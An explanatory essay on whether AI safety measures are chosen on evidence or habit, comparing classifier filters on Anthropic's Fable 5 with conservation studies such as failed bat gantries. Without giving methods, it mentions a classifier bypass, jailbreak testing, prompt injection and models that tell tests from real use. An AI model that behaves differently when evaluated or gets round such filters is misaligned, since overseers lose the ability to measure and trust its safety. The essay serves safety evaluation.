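# Do AI safety practitioners choose interventions based on evidence or on habit?

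## What it means to choose a safety measure on evidence

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models take steps to make those models less likely to cause harm. People in the field call these steps safety measures, safeguards, mitigations or interventions. A company whose new model is good at breaking into computers might add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, retrain the model to refuse them, or restrict access to customers it trusts. Each option has drawbacks, and any of them can fail. The people choosing among them may rely on results showing what works, or on what is familiar and what other companies do.

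Conservation is a useful comparison for AI safety because researchers have already surveyed conservation managers on the same question. Many managers chose actions based on experience and custom, even where studies of what works existed.

### A choice from 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced the choice between restricting and filtering. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop it from responding, so that a weaker model answers instead.

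Three days later the US government put export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In exchange, it accepted more false alarms on routine coding work. The company had also launched the model with a filter so broad that it blocked almost every biology question. The alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

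Company staff and executives make most of these decisions. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. In its scorecard of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group.

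Outsiders do some of the checking. Those who checked Fable 5 included hired red-teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave to find its faults), the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI has also had outside organisations test its models, in some cases both with and without the safety measures.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, sorts the available measures into five families:

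- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing certain material from its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to its intended goals when it acts on its own.
- Detection and intervention surrounds the model with automated monitors, such as Fable 5's classifiers, and blocks or flags what they catch.
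- Access control limits who can use the model and which outside systems the model can reach.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help other people defend themselves, for example by sharing threat reports or improving the screening of DNA orders.

All five have weaknesses. A user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo a model's tendency to refuse. Developers therefore combine several measures. This is sensible engineering, but when nothing bad happens, it's difficult to tell which measure was responsible.

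### The counterfactual test

A choice is evidence-based if different results would have led to a different choice. Suppose a company tests a filter and then installs it. The choice was based on evidence if a bad result would have led the company to return to restricted access instead. If the company would have installed the filter whatever the result, even a careful test played no part in the decision.

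The test must realistically have been able to produce the "different results." In one set of Anthropic's evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Nobody in those evaluations tried to evade the classifiers, so a much weaker filter might have passed too. Anthropic ran other tests that did include attempts to evade them.

The definition concerns how a choice was made, and a choice made purely from habit can still be right. Outsiders can't directly observe how a choice was made. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing of the June release to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Her explanation implies that the company would have waited if it had been less confident, but nobody can rerun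 the decision to check.

If a decision changes when results come in, that is a weak sign to outsiders that it was based on evidence. Anthropic retrained its classifier after a report of a bypass, while the export controls were in force. Its own tests had already found that every other model it tried, including small, older ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. By that evidence the bypass gave attackers nothing new, so although the report changed the decision, the evidence about harm may not have.

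The other sign is a written statement, made in advance, of what would change the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to requiring one. Under it, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. But the framework leaves the question of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold partly to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider can't tell which result would have changed that judgment.

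A team acting out of habit fails the test because it does for this model what it did for the last one, and no result would have changed that. Imitation is less clear-cut. A company is using evidence second-hand if it copies a rival's filter because the rival tested it, and wouldn't have copied it had the results been poor. But a company that copies the filter because everyone else has one isn't using evidence, and if everyone else reasoned the same way, the whole industry may rely on a measure that nobody checked.

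The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness. For example, nearly all advanced models go through adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train the model to resist them, but attackers keep finding new attacks that work. Companies imitating one another would produce this pattern, but so would each company testing the method privately and finding it better than nothing.

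### When experience counts as evidence

Practitioners often have no study to consult and rely on professional judgement, which is not necessarily habit. Someone who has handled hundreds of similar cases and learned how each one turned out has evidence, even if they never wrote it up.

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out when such judgement deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts' successes and Kahneman their errors, but they mostly agreed, and they settled on two conditions. The environment has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person needs an adequate opportunity to learn them. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions when they sense that a building is about to collapse. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information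 that would help predict it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, are more specific about what learning requires, which is immediate and accurate feedback.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a person meets these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He continued to feel certain even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

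The same professional can also be skilled at one task and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein note that financial auditors may do well with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less well at spotting signs of fraud. AI safety work probably divides in a similar way. A red-teamer who types in an attack learns within seconds whether it got past the filter, and after a few thousand attempts should have a good sense of where filters are weak. An executive who judges that the filter will stop a terrorist from building a weapon gets almost no feedback. Such attacks are rare even without a filter, so a year without one is little evidence that the filter works.

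The available feedback on a safety measure can be lopsided. Users complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, but nobody reports that it let a dangerous one through. A team that relied only on complaints would therefore loosen its filters. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly so that staff can look for attacks spread across many requests, which is one way to find some of the dangerous requests that nobody reports.

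Experience can mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for situations where this happens, along with the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true. Experience with AI testing can mislead too, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. A tester who watches such a model behave well in test after test may grow more confident while learning little about how it behaves in real use.

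### How much a study can show

Studies differ in how many rival explanations they rule out. The usual ranking puts randomised comparison first, followed by before-and-after comparison, uncontrolled observation and opinion.

In a randomised comparison, chance decides who gets the measure, so the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries cut the time clinicians spend on documentation. The trial would establish the time saving, but not that the summaries kept their clinical meaning or that later care was safe. To test a safety measure, researchers could randomly give half of a group of testers a model with a filter and the other half the same model without one, then compare how far each half got with a harmful task. Standards for similar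 trials are starting to appear, including *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns how AI systems affect human performance.

A before-and-after comparison measures the same thing on either side of a change. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in its testing. That drop alone doesn't show whether the filter became more accurate or just more lenient. The company says it verified that the new filter would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no figure for this.

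Uncontrolled observation has no comparison. Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding faults. In over 1,000 hours, testers found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what the same people would have found in the same hours against an older filter. The UK's AI Security Institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

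Opinion is the weakest kind of evidence. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have excellent data, but a reader who gets only their verdict is relying on their opinion.

Unlike practitioners in most fields, AI developers can send identical prompts to a model with its filter on and with its filter off, at little cost, and get a very clean comparison. But they can't easily reproduce a determined attacker who has months to work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers try to compensate by giving testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have.

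The ranking also doesn't reflect whether a study measured the right outcome. A randomised trial that counts only false alarms can't show whether a filter stops attacks, and a plain record of real incidents might be more useful.

### Four failures that look alike

When a company adopts a safety measure without publishing proof that it works, outsiders can't easily tell whether it ignored good studies or had none to read. At least four things may have gone wrong.

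1. No study exists. One governance expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". The remedy is for somebody to pay for the research and run it. Urging practitioners to read more would achieve nothing.
2. A study exists, but its owner keeps it private or the people choosing can't find it. Developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues note. New research might only repeat what a rival already knows, so the remedy is disclosure, together with summaries that gather the scattered results in one place.
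3. The people choosing know the results and disregard them. Publication can't help, because they already have the information. The remedy has to change their incentives or limit their discretion, for example through a rule that a failed test blocks release. Some care is needed with this diagnosis, since setting aside a weak study, or one done on a very different model, is good judgement.
4. The company adopts a measure and never tests it. This can happen even when sound research supported the original choice, because attackers adapt and models change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, accordingly requires evidence that controls remain effective over time. The remedy is testing after adoption, by someone with a duty to act on the result.

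Each of these failures makes the others more likely. If a company never tests its filter, the next company considering the same filter has no study to consult. But only some of the failures support the charge that practitioners act out of habit, such as disregarding known results or leaving a measure untested when testing it would take little time or money. A practitioner who looked for a study, found none and made a reasonable guess has done nothing wrong, and if they then test the guess and publish the result, others will have evidence to use.

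## What conservation managers did with the evidence they had

The manager of a nature reserve can often deal with a threat in several ways. If foxes are eating the eggs of ground-nesting birds, the manager can fence the nesting area, kill the foxes, put cages over individual nests or plant thicker cover. Researchers have tested some measures of this kind but not others. Since the early 2000s, a group of conservation scientists who take evidence-based medicine as their model has asked how much those tests affect what managers do.

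### Where managers say they get their information

In *Assessing conservation managements evidence-base*, Pullin and Knight (2005) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to survey people who write management plans for protected areas at major conservation organisations in the UK and Australia. They concluded that most decisions rested on experience rather than evidence, because the plan writers couldn't easily get hold of the research and their organisations did little to monitor whether their own actions worked.

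Other surveys found much the same. *The use of evidence in decision-making by practitioners*, by Ausden and Walsh, lists ten surveys from 2004 to 2017, covering the UK, South Africa, Australia, Brazil and the US. Managers usually said personal experience was the source they used most often. In Walsh's survey in the UK and South Africa, practitioners also relied heavily on monitoring data and on advice from scientific advisers and managers, but rarely used scientific papers directly.

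Ausden, an ecologist at the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), and Walsh warn against concluding that managers ignore science. A manager's daily decisions usually fall within a plan that other people helped to write, and those people may have consulted the research. Managers may also forget where they learned a method, so someone who read a paper ten years ago and has worked that way ever since may now call the source "personal experience".

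Managers may also use research without reading it themselves, by acting on advice from colleagues who do. The RSPB employs ecological advisers who follow the literature and turn it into advice for particular reserves, at about 4% of the cost of running the reserves. When Walsh surveyed 36 of the charity's practitioners, they valued the advisers' help even more than scientists' help.

The surveys show that managers seldom read papers, but not that they choose interventions from habit. Asking managers where they got their information can't show whether different results would have changed their choices. Watching what they do when they receive results is more informative.

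### Evidence complacency and the bat bridges

William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, and his colleague Claire Wordley thought that research results often changed nothing. In *Evidence complacency hampers conservation* (2017), they called this problem "evidence complacency", which Mongabay, an environmental news site, described as a culture in which people don't seek or use the evidence available to them and don't test the effect of their actions. In *Making conservation work*, an interview in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, Sutherland described it as people's tendency to think "that their knowledge is sufficient".

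The two researchers suggested several causes, including poor training in how to use evidence and the effort of checking it. They also listed a lack of evidence relevant to the decision at hand, though a manager who lacks such evidence is hardly complacent in the ordinary sense.

Their example was the bat gantry, or bat bridge. Bats tend to follow hedgerows and lines of trees between their roosts and feeding grounds, and they keep to the same routes for years. When a new road cuts across those routes, the builder has to do something about it because European law protects bats. A gantry is a pair of pylons with wires strung between them across the road. Designers expected bats to detect the wires by echo, treat them as a continuation of the hedge, and follow them over the traffic.

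In 2008 a public inquiry asked John Altringham, a bat researcher at the University of Leeds, for evidence on whether measures such as bat gantries worked. Altringham, Berthinussen and Wordley report in *Generating, collating and using evidence for conservation* that he found no quantitative evidence either way. Builders put up about 15 gantries in the UK and continental Europe over roughly a decade. Early studies of road crossings generally treated a structure as working if bats had been seen near it.

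Berthinussen and Altringham (2012) then ran the missing test in *Do Bat Gantries and Underpasses Help Bats Cross Roads Safely?*, studying four gantries and three underpasses in northern England. Observers with bat detectors stood on both sides of the road for 90 minutes at a time, at dusk and before dawn, and noted how high each bat flew and how far it was from the gantry wires. The researchers classed any crossing below 5 metres as unsafe, because the tallest lorries in Britain reach 4.9 metres. They counted a bat as using the gantry if it flew above that height and within 2 metres of the wires, or within 5 metres on a looser definition. Where possible, they also watched nearby spots where the road had cut a bat route but there was no gantry or underpass.

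The observers recorded bats crossing the road 1,343 times at the four gantry sites. The bats flew within 2 metres of the wires at a safe height in only 41 of those crossings, and in 885 they flew low enough for a lorry to hit them. One gantry had stood for nine years, 10 to 15 metres from the bats' old route through a wood, and the bats were still using that route.

An underpass on an existing bat route did far better, and 864 of the 904 bats that crossed there used it. At the other two underpasses, which were off the original routes, most bats flew over the road instead. So there was an effective option, at least for some sites.

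The study was small, and Berthinussen and Altringham acknowledge that it can't be definitive. They also had no reliable counts from before the roads opened, so they couldn't say what had happened to the bat populations. At two of the four gantries, most bats crossed at a safe height. But few of those bats were near the wires, and across all sites bats flew higher where the roadside banks were higher, so the safe crossings may have been due more to the banks than to the gantries.

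Consultants' reports had counted several of the failed structures as working because bats used them, but left out how many bats were still crossing through the traffic. *Does evidence quality complacency hamper conservation?*, an ECOS reply to Sutherland and Wordley, argues that bad evidence of this kind is as serious a problem as neglected evidence. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted only the dangerous requests its filter blocked.

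Gantry building continued after 2012. Six more went up over the A11 in Norfolk in 2014, at a reported cost of £350,000. People had suggested that other designs might work where the first had failed, and these gantries used wire mesh. Altringham and Berthinussen tested the mesh design too and found it equally ineffective. Most bats were flying below five metres, according to ITV's *£350,000 bat bridges aren't working, study finds* (2015). A scientific review, *Roads and bats*, noted in 2016 that new road designs still often included gantries. By 2018 seven more were under construction on a new road around Norwich, at a cost of over £1 million.

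This time the road's consent order required monitoring, and Highways Magazine reported the results from a year after the road opened. The surveyors found no dead bats, and 58% of bats at the gantries crossed at a safe height, but only 48% crossed within a set distance of a gantry. The 58% doesn't show that the wires helped, since 59% crossed safely at one of the gantries that had failed the 2012 test. Mott MacDonald, the engineering firm that did the monitoring, stresses in *NDR Ecological Post-Construction Monitoring* (2021) that the design also depends on roadside planting, which takes time to grow. That might explain part of the shortfall, although the nine-year-old gantry in the 2012 study had mature woodland on both sides and still didn't work.

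How much blame the builders deserve depends on the date:

- Before 2012 they had no study to consult. Their fault was to build the same thing again and again without testing it.
- In 2014 they had a study of a different design. Altringham and colleagues think that the A11 gantries were probably planned before the study came out, and nobody revised the plans.
- After 2015 both designs had failed their tests, and the Norwich gantries went ahead anyway. The environmental statement for that road dates from 2014, so here too a plan was already in place when the results came in.

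In the two later cases, people chose a measure before they had the evidence and didn't reconsider once they had it. That fits the definition of a habitual choice fairly well, but it's a different failing from never looking at the evidence.

Other road builders did respond. Those working on an A40 scheme in Wales chose underpasses of various sizes, put many of them on known bat routes and paid for more rigorous monitoring. The plan for an extension of the M4 motorway drew extensively on Altringham and Berthinussen's research, but almost all the culverts it proposed were, according to the plan itself, too small for the bats in question. Citing a study in a planning document is therefore weak evidence that the study affected the plan.

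The builders were also in a different position from reserve managers. A developer needs a measure that satisfies the law, and a gantry could do that as long as experts said it would work. Ausden and Walsh suspect that ineffective measures are more common in such cases, where the developer may care little whether the measure works, than on reserves run by organisations with scientific staff. If they are right, the gantries, conservation's best-known example of evidence complacency, are a poor guide to how conservation managers behave.

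### An experiment with 92 practitioners

In *The effect of scientific evidence on conservation practitioners’ management decisions*, Walsh, Dicks and Sutherland (2014) tested what managers do when given the research. They recruited people who had worked on protecting birds from predators within the past five years. Their first online survey listed 28 measures and asked participants which they had heard of or used, and how much research they thought existed on each.

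The researchers then sent a second survey with a synopsis that summarised the studies on each measure. While reading it, participants marked whether they were now more likely to use each measure, less likely, or neither. Ninety-two people from 26 countries took part in both surveys, most of them from the UK, New Zealand and Australia. They had worked in conservation for an average of 18.5 years.

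Separately, ten experts on bird predation used the same synopsis to rate the measures' effectiveness from −10 (harmful) to 100 (highly effective), and certainty from 0 to 100 based on the amount and quality of evidence. They scored the measures in three rounds. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous scores and comments and could revise their own (the Delphi method). The researchers used the median of the final scores to judge whether practitioners had understood the evidence.

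On average, participants changed how likely they were to use 45.7% of the measures, and 85 of the 92 did so for at least one. They became more likely to use the measures the experts rated as effective and less likely to use the ineffective ones. For example, 47% became more likely to use artificial nests that discourage predators, and 78% of those people had never used them.

All the studies in the synopsis had already been published elsewhere, so the participants could have read them years earlier. Most participants changed some of their views after reading a summary, which suggests that they hadn't known the results, rather than known and dismissed them.

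### What experience added

More experienced practitioners changed their minds less. In the best-fitting statistical model, someone with one year in conservation would change their mind about roughly 65% of the measures, and someone with 40 years about roughly 27%. The evidence for this is not very strong, because a model that left out experience fitted only slightly worse.

Prior knowledge of the research doesn't seem to explain this result. Veterans' initial estimates of how much evidence existed were no more accurate than newcomers', and perhaps slightly less accurate. Veterans had, however, used more of the measures themselves. Walsh and colleagues suggest that veterans may have found good methods through trial and error and advice from colleagues, but warn that they may also cling to outdated information.

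The finding may not apply everywhere. Walsh and colleagues cite a study of elephant management in South Africa in which the most experienced managers were more likely to use science than mid-career managers.

The answers to the first survey suggest that practitioners weren't simply acting out of habit. Before anyone had read the synopsis, practitioners were already more likely to have used the measures that experts later rated as effective, which would be hard to explain if custom had nothing to do with what works. This earlier use of effective measures also accounts for much of the resistance to change. Of the people who didn't change their view of the most effective measure, controlling mammals on islands, 69% had already used it.

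Managers may have learned what works from feedback rather than from reading. A manager who removes rats from an island can see whether the seabirds recover, but nobody routinely counted bats flying over a road in the dark. Managers' choices might also influence the evidence, if researchers tend to study the measures that managers already favour.

### Shown to do little, or never tested

The experts' scores separate two situations that are easy to confuse. Three of the 28 measures illustrate the difference:

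| Measure | Effectiveness | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling mammalian predators on islands | 80.5 | 77.5 |
| Aversive conditioning, which teaches predators to avoid nests | 9 | 60 |
| Lion dung to deter domestic cats | No score | 0 |

The evidence on island predators is good and favourable. Fairly good evidence indicates that aversive conditioning does little, so a manager who keeps using it needs a special reason, such as a site very different from those in the studies. The researchers found no evidence on lion dung. It might work well or be useless, so it is sensible to try it on a small scale and count the birds. In a later summary of bat research, Sutherland (2021) explains that when there is no evidence on a measure, both its benefits and its harms are unknown.

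After reading the synopsis, participants became less likely to use ineffective measures, but also less likely to use measures with no evidence behind them. They seem to have treated untested measures somewhat like ineffective ones. Choosing a proven measure over an untested one makes sense when both are available, but if everyone abandons the untested measures, nobody will find out whether they work. A similar summary of AI safety measures could push companies towards the measures researchers happen to have studied.

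A low effectiveness score is more tentative when the certainty score is also low. Using several barriers around a nest scored 7 for effectiveness, even lower than aversive conditioning, but its certainty score was only 17, so the next study could easily change the effectiveness score.

Well-supported negative findings were rare. Eight of the 28 measures had a certainty score of 45 or more, and only one of those, aversive conditioning, had an effectiveness score below 45. Untested measures were more common, at five of the 28. The untested share was much higher in the first synopsis on bat conservation, from 2013, which Altringham and colleagues describe. It found no evidence on 48 of 78 measures, many of them in routine use, and too little to judge another 12, so for most measures, bat conservationists had no adequate evidence to neglect.

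### How far the experiment can be trusted

The main weakness is that the experiment measured intentions. Nobody checked whether the participants went on to manage their sites differently, or whether any more birds survived. Participants who clicked "more likely" may not have followed through, since an action such as putting up a fence takes money and permission. The researchers also asked people to report their own change instead of comparing ratings from before and after the reading, and people who know they are being studied may report a change to please the researchers.

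The study also had no control group. Every participant read the synopsis, so nobody knows how many would have reported a change after reading something less informative or just thinking about the measures for an hour.

The sample probably leaned towards managers who like evidence. The researchers recruited by snowball sampling, in which contacts pass a survey on to other contacts, and managers who distrust science are less likely to read a research summary. Walsh and colleagues say the result may be an overestimate. The experiment shows that many willing managers can understand a good summary and say they would act on it, but it can't show how common such managers are.

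### Doctors given similar help

Medical researchers had already run experiments of this kind, some on real treatment decisions. Walsh and colleagues cite three:

- Sackett and Straus studied junior doctors who looked up evidence on their patients' cases. The doctors corrected 23% of their decisions and started new treatments or tests in another 25% of cases.
- Lucas and colleagues gave physicians the results of literature searches about specific patients. The physicians changed 18% of their treatment decisions.
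- McGowan and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which practitioners could send in clinical questions. Those who received answers improved 63% of their decisions, compared with 14.9% in a control group that sent in questions and got nothing back.

The 63% combines three outcomes. Practitioners prescribed a more effective treatment in 20.1% of cases, learned something relevant in 37.3%, and remembered something they had forgotten in 5.6%. The treatment changed in about a fifth of cases both in this trial and in the one by Lucas and colleagues.

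That is less than half the 45.7% in the conservation experiment. Doctors may have known more to begin with, leaving less to correct. Another likely reason is that the doctors were making real decisions about patients, while the conservation managers were stating intentions. If so, the share of conservation decisions that would really change is probably well below 45.7%, though still large enough to matter.

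An example from medicine also shows how people can react to results they don't like. Altringham and colleagues retell a story from Archie Cochrane, an early champion of evidence-based medicine. In 1971 Cochrane had preliminary results from a trial comparing home care with care in the new hospital coronary units. Slightly fewer patients had died in the home-care group. Cochrane swapped the two numbers and showed them to some cardiologists, who declared the trial unethical and demanded that it stop. He then gave them the true figures and challenged them to call just as loudly for the coronary units to close, but nobody spoke.

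The difference was small and the results were preliminary, so silence was defensible. But the cardiologists had been ready to act on a difference of the same size when it favoured their own units. A synopsis can't do much about that, because they already had the evidence, and whether they counted it depended on which side it supported.

### What the critics say

Some critics think the whole programme takes too narrow a view of evidence. In 2013 the Cambridge researchers Adams and Sandbrook pointed out in *Conservation, evidence and policy* that the Conservation Evidence website, which publishes the synopses, accepted only studies that had measured effects quantitatively. That rule excludes what local people have learned from long observation, as well as research such as an ethnographic study in Papua New Guinea that explained why a conservation and development project had failed.

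Adams and Sandbrook also doubt that poor decisions come mainly from a lack of information. Many conservation decisions are political, and the people involved want different things. Presenting such a decision as a technical question about "what works" can hide the disagreement and override people who have no scientific studies to cite. Adams and Sandbrook prefer the term "evidence-informed" conservation, in which science is one source among many.

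They accept that the stricter approach suits tightly defined problems, such as pest control and the siting of nest boxes. Protecting birds from predators is another, so the results of the 2014 experiment may not carry over to a manager who is trying to reduce poverty around a national park.

The bat gantries seem to count against the first point. Consultants reported seeing bats near the wires. A broader definition of evidence would include such first-hand observations, but they misled people because there was no comparison. The "evidence-informed" standard is also so easy to meet that the M4 plan would qualify, since its writers had certainly read the research. Edward Game of The Nature Conservancy, a large conservation charity, took a middle position, telling Mongabay that expert judgement is an important form of evidence but that conservationists should use it more transparently and rigorously.

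Other critics blame researchers. O'Connell and White (2017) did so in *Academics can also be culprits of evidence complacency*, a reply to Sutherland and Wordley in the same journal. There is a good case that researchers share the blame. Ausden and Walsh report that only a small proportion of papers in ecological journals contain information useful to practitioners, and that most people outside universities would struggle to follow many of the results. Journals also charge for access. Wordley also complained about paywalls and jargon, and the synopses are partly an attempt to get round both.

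Practitioners' more practical objection is that the studies don't fit their sites. Reviews of the research may conclude that fences against predators usually help many kinds of birds in many habitats. The manager already suspects this, and wants to know how to protect one species from the foxes on one piece of land. Ausden and Walsh give examples of site-specific problems. Where there are badgers, the bottom wires need to be arranged differently. A larger fenced area holds more habitat for chicks, but makes it harder to kill a fox that gets in. At an urban site with no mains electricity, thieves may take the fence's batteries.

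No review will cover all these details, and a manager who settles them from experience isn't neglecting evidence. But the objection applies much more to how to build the fence than to whether to build one. For deciding whether to build it, Ausden and Walsh think that summaries of specific actions, such as the Conservation Evidence synopses, may be more useful than broad reviews, especially alongside advice from someone who knows similar sites.

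They also concede that there is little evidence that using science improves conservation outcomes. Louise Glew of the conservation charity WWF suggested to Mongabay that managers and their funders could help fill such gaps by setting up projects as experiments wherever possible. A manager who doubts that the published studies apply could fence half the nesting area, leave the other half open and count the chicks in each.

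## How much evidence exists on whether AI safety measures work

No one had studied most bat conservation measures, so managers had no evidence to consult when choosing them. The people who choose AI safety measures may be in the same position. Researchers have run many tests of how AI models respond to prompts, but they have done far less to find out whether safety measures reduce harm once the public is using the model.

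### Progress in tests, little data from real use

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a broad review of research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues describe some progress in tests. One example is resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. According to developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, attackers who had ten attempts at a model succeeded less and less often over that period, though still at a relatively high rate.

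Much less is known about what happens after release. Bengio and colleagues say there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge how well current practices reduce risk.

Test scores can't fill this gap, because they are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong test scores.

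*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the unresolved problems at each stage of risk management and calls the evidence on whether AI controls work "severely limited". Engineers in older industries know the limits of a control from years of operating it, but many AI controls are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record in real use.

Public databases of AI incidents provide only a little evidence on whether safety measures work. Reporting is voluntary, so the entries lean towards cases that attracted attention. Researchers also can't use the databases to calculate how often safety measures fail, because nobody files a report when a measure works.

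Ziosi and colleagues also sort the gaps by cause. They attribute the uncertainty about how well controls work to a lack of scientific consensus, but class the weak incentives to monitor models after release as a failure of implementation. The charge of habit is therefore stronger when a company could monitor its own model but chooses not to than when a practitioner lacks an answer because scientists haven't settled the question.

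### What 2,182 safety papers rest on

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted the kinds of evidence in published AI safety research as part of a larger argument about whether that research addresses harm to Black people.

Silva collected 69,344 papers from the main programmes of ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and everything else. A related model then examined the 3,172 candidate safety papers more closely, kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal, and labelled their methods and evidence. A paper could have more than one label.

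| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Over six years, about 24 safety papers studied people, 17 drew on systems in real use, and 9 audited such a system.

Not all of the 2,182 papers test a safety measure. The largest group, 761 papers, is about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, and much of that work doesn't test one. Only 124 papers had safeguards as their main topic. Automated metrics can also be good evidence. For example, a researcher can find out whether a filter stops 10,000 known attacks by sending them to the filter and having a program score the replies.

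The count also misses some evidence. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a study with human testers if its abstract didn't mention the testers. Silva left out journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports, and companies often publish what they learn from real use in reports of their own. The 0.8% therefore probably understates how much of this evidence exists.

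The labels may also be wrong. Silva had a model from a different family relabel samples of the papers, and a human checked the disagreements, but the published checks don't cover the evidence labels. The results also depend on how "safety" is defined. Silva compared them with another team's earlier classification, and only 27.3% of the matched papers that team had called safety research met Silva's narrower definition.

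If the 0.8% figure were too low by two or three percentage points, the true share would be several times larger. Studies of deployed systems would still be rare, and an error of that size would not explain the gap between 0.8% and 93.8%.

### Why there are so few studies of people

*Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17 of them. In every discipline compared, the researchers valued studies of people more than they practised them. They rated what had held them back on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of time received the highest rating (2.6), followed by funding (2.3) and access to participants (1.8).

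One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a study of people working with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a grant. These are individual examples, not averages, but the difference in cost helps explain why automated metrics dominate.

Habit seems to play some part among researchers too. Those with a technical background saw less advantage in studying people than those who research AI in its social setting. They were also more likely to say that uncertainty about the methods, or a preference for existing data, had held them back. But they rated lack of time well above either. Some objections to such studies are also reasonable. Interviewees complained about badly designed trials, and one pointed out that developers update models too often for researchers to retest each version with people.

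The researchers recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so the interviewees were probably more interested in studying people than most researchers are. Few worked in industry, which is a serious gap because companies control most of the data on real use. The survey covered studies of people in general, including interviews about harm, so it doesn't show how many researchers want to test safety measures in particular.

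### What a perfect test result can show

Suppose a company sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model, and its filter stops every one. The filter might still miss other harmful requests.

Let p be the share of such requests that the filter lets through. The chance of stopping any one request is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance of stopping all 1,000 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution to

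(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number of trials n without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3.)

A test of this size can reliably expose a filter that lets through 1% of requests, which would get a perfect score only about once in 23,000 tests. But a filter that lets through 0.1% would get a perfect score 37% of the time, so the test can't reliably tell it from a filter that never fails.

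At the upper bound of 0.3%, a million requests of the same kind would produce 3,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. That bound may be low enough if the failures are rude replies, but 3,000 useful answers to people building weapons would be a disaster. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that rarely fails on a single request therefore protects much better when the company also detects and bans people who keep trying.

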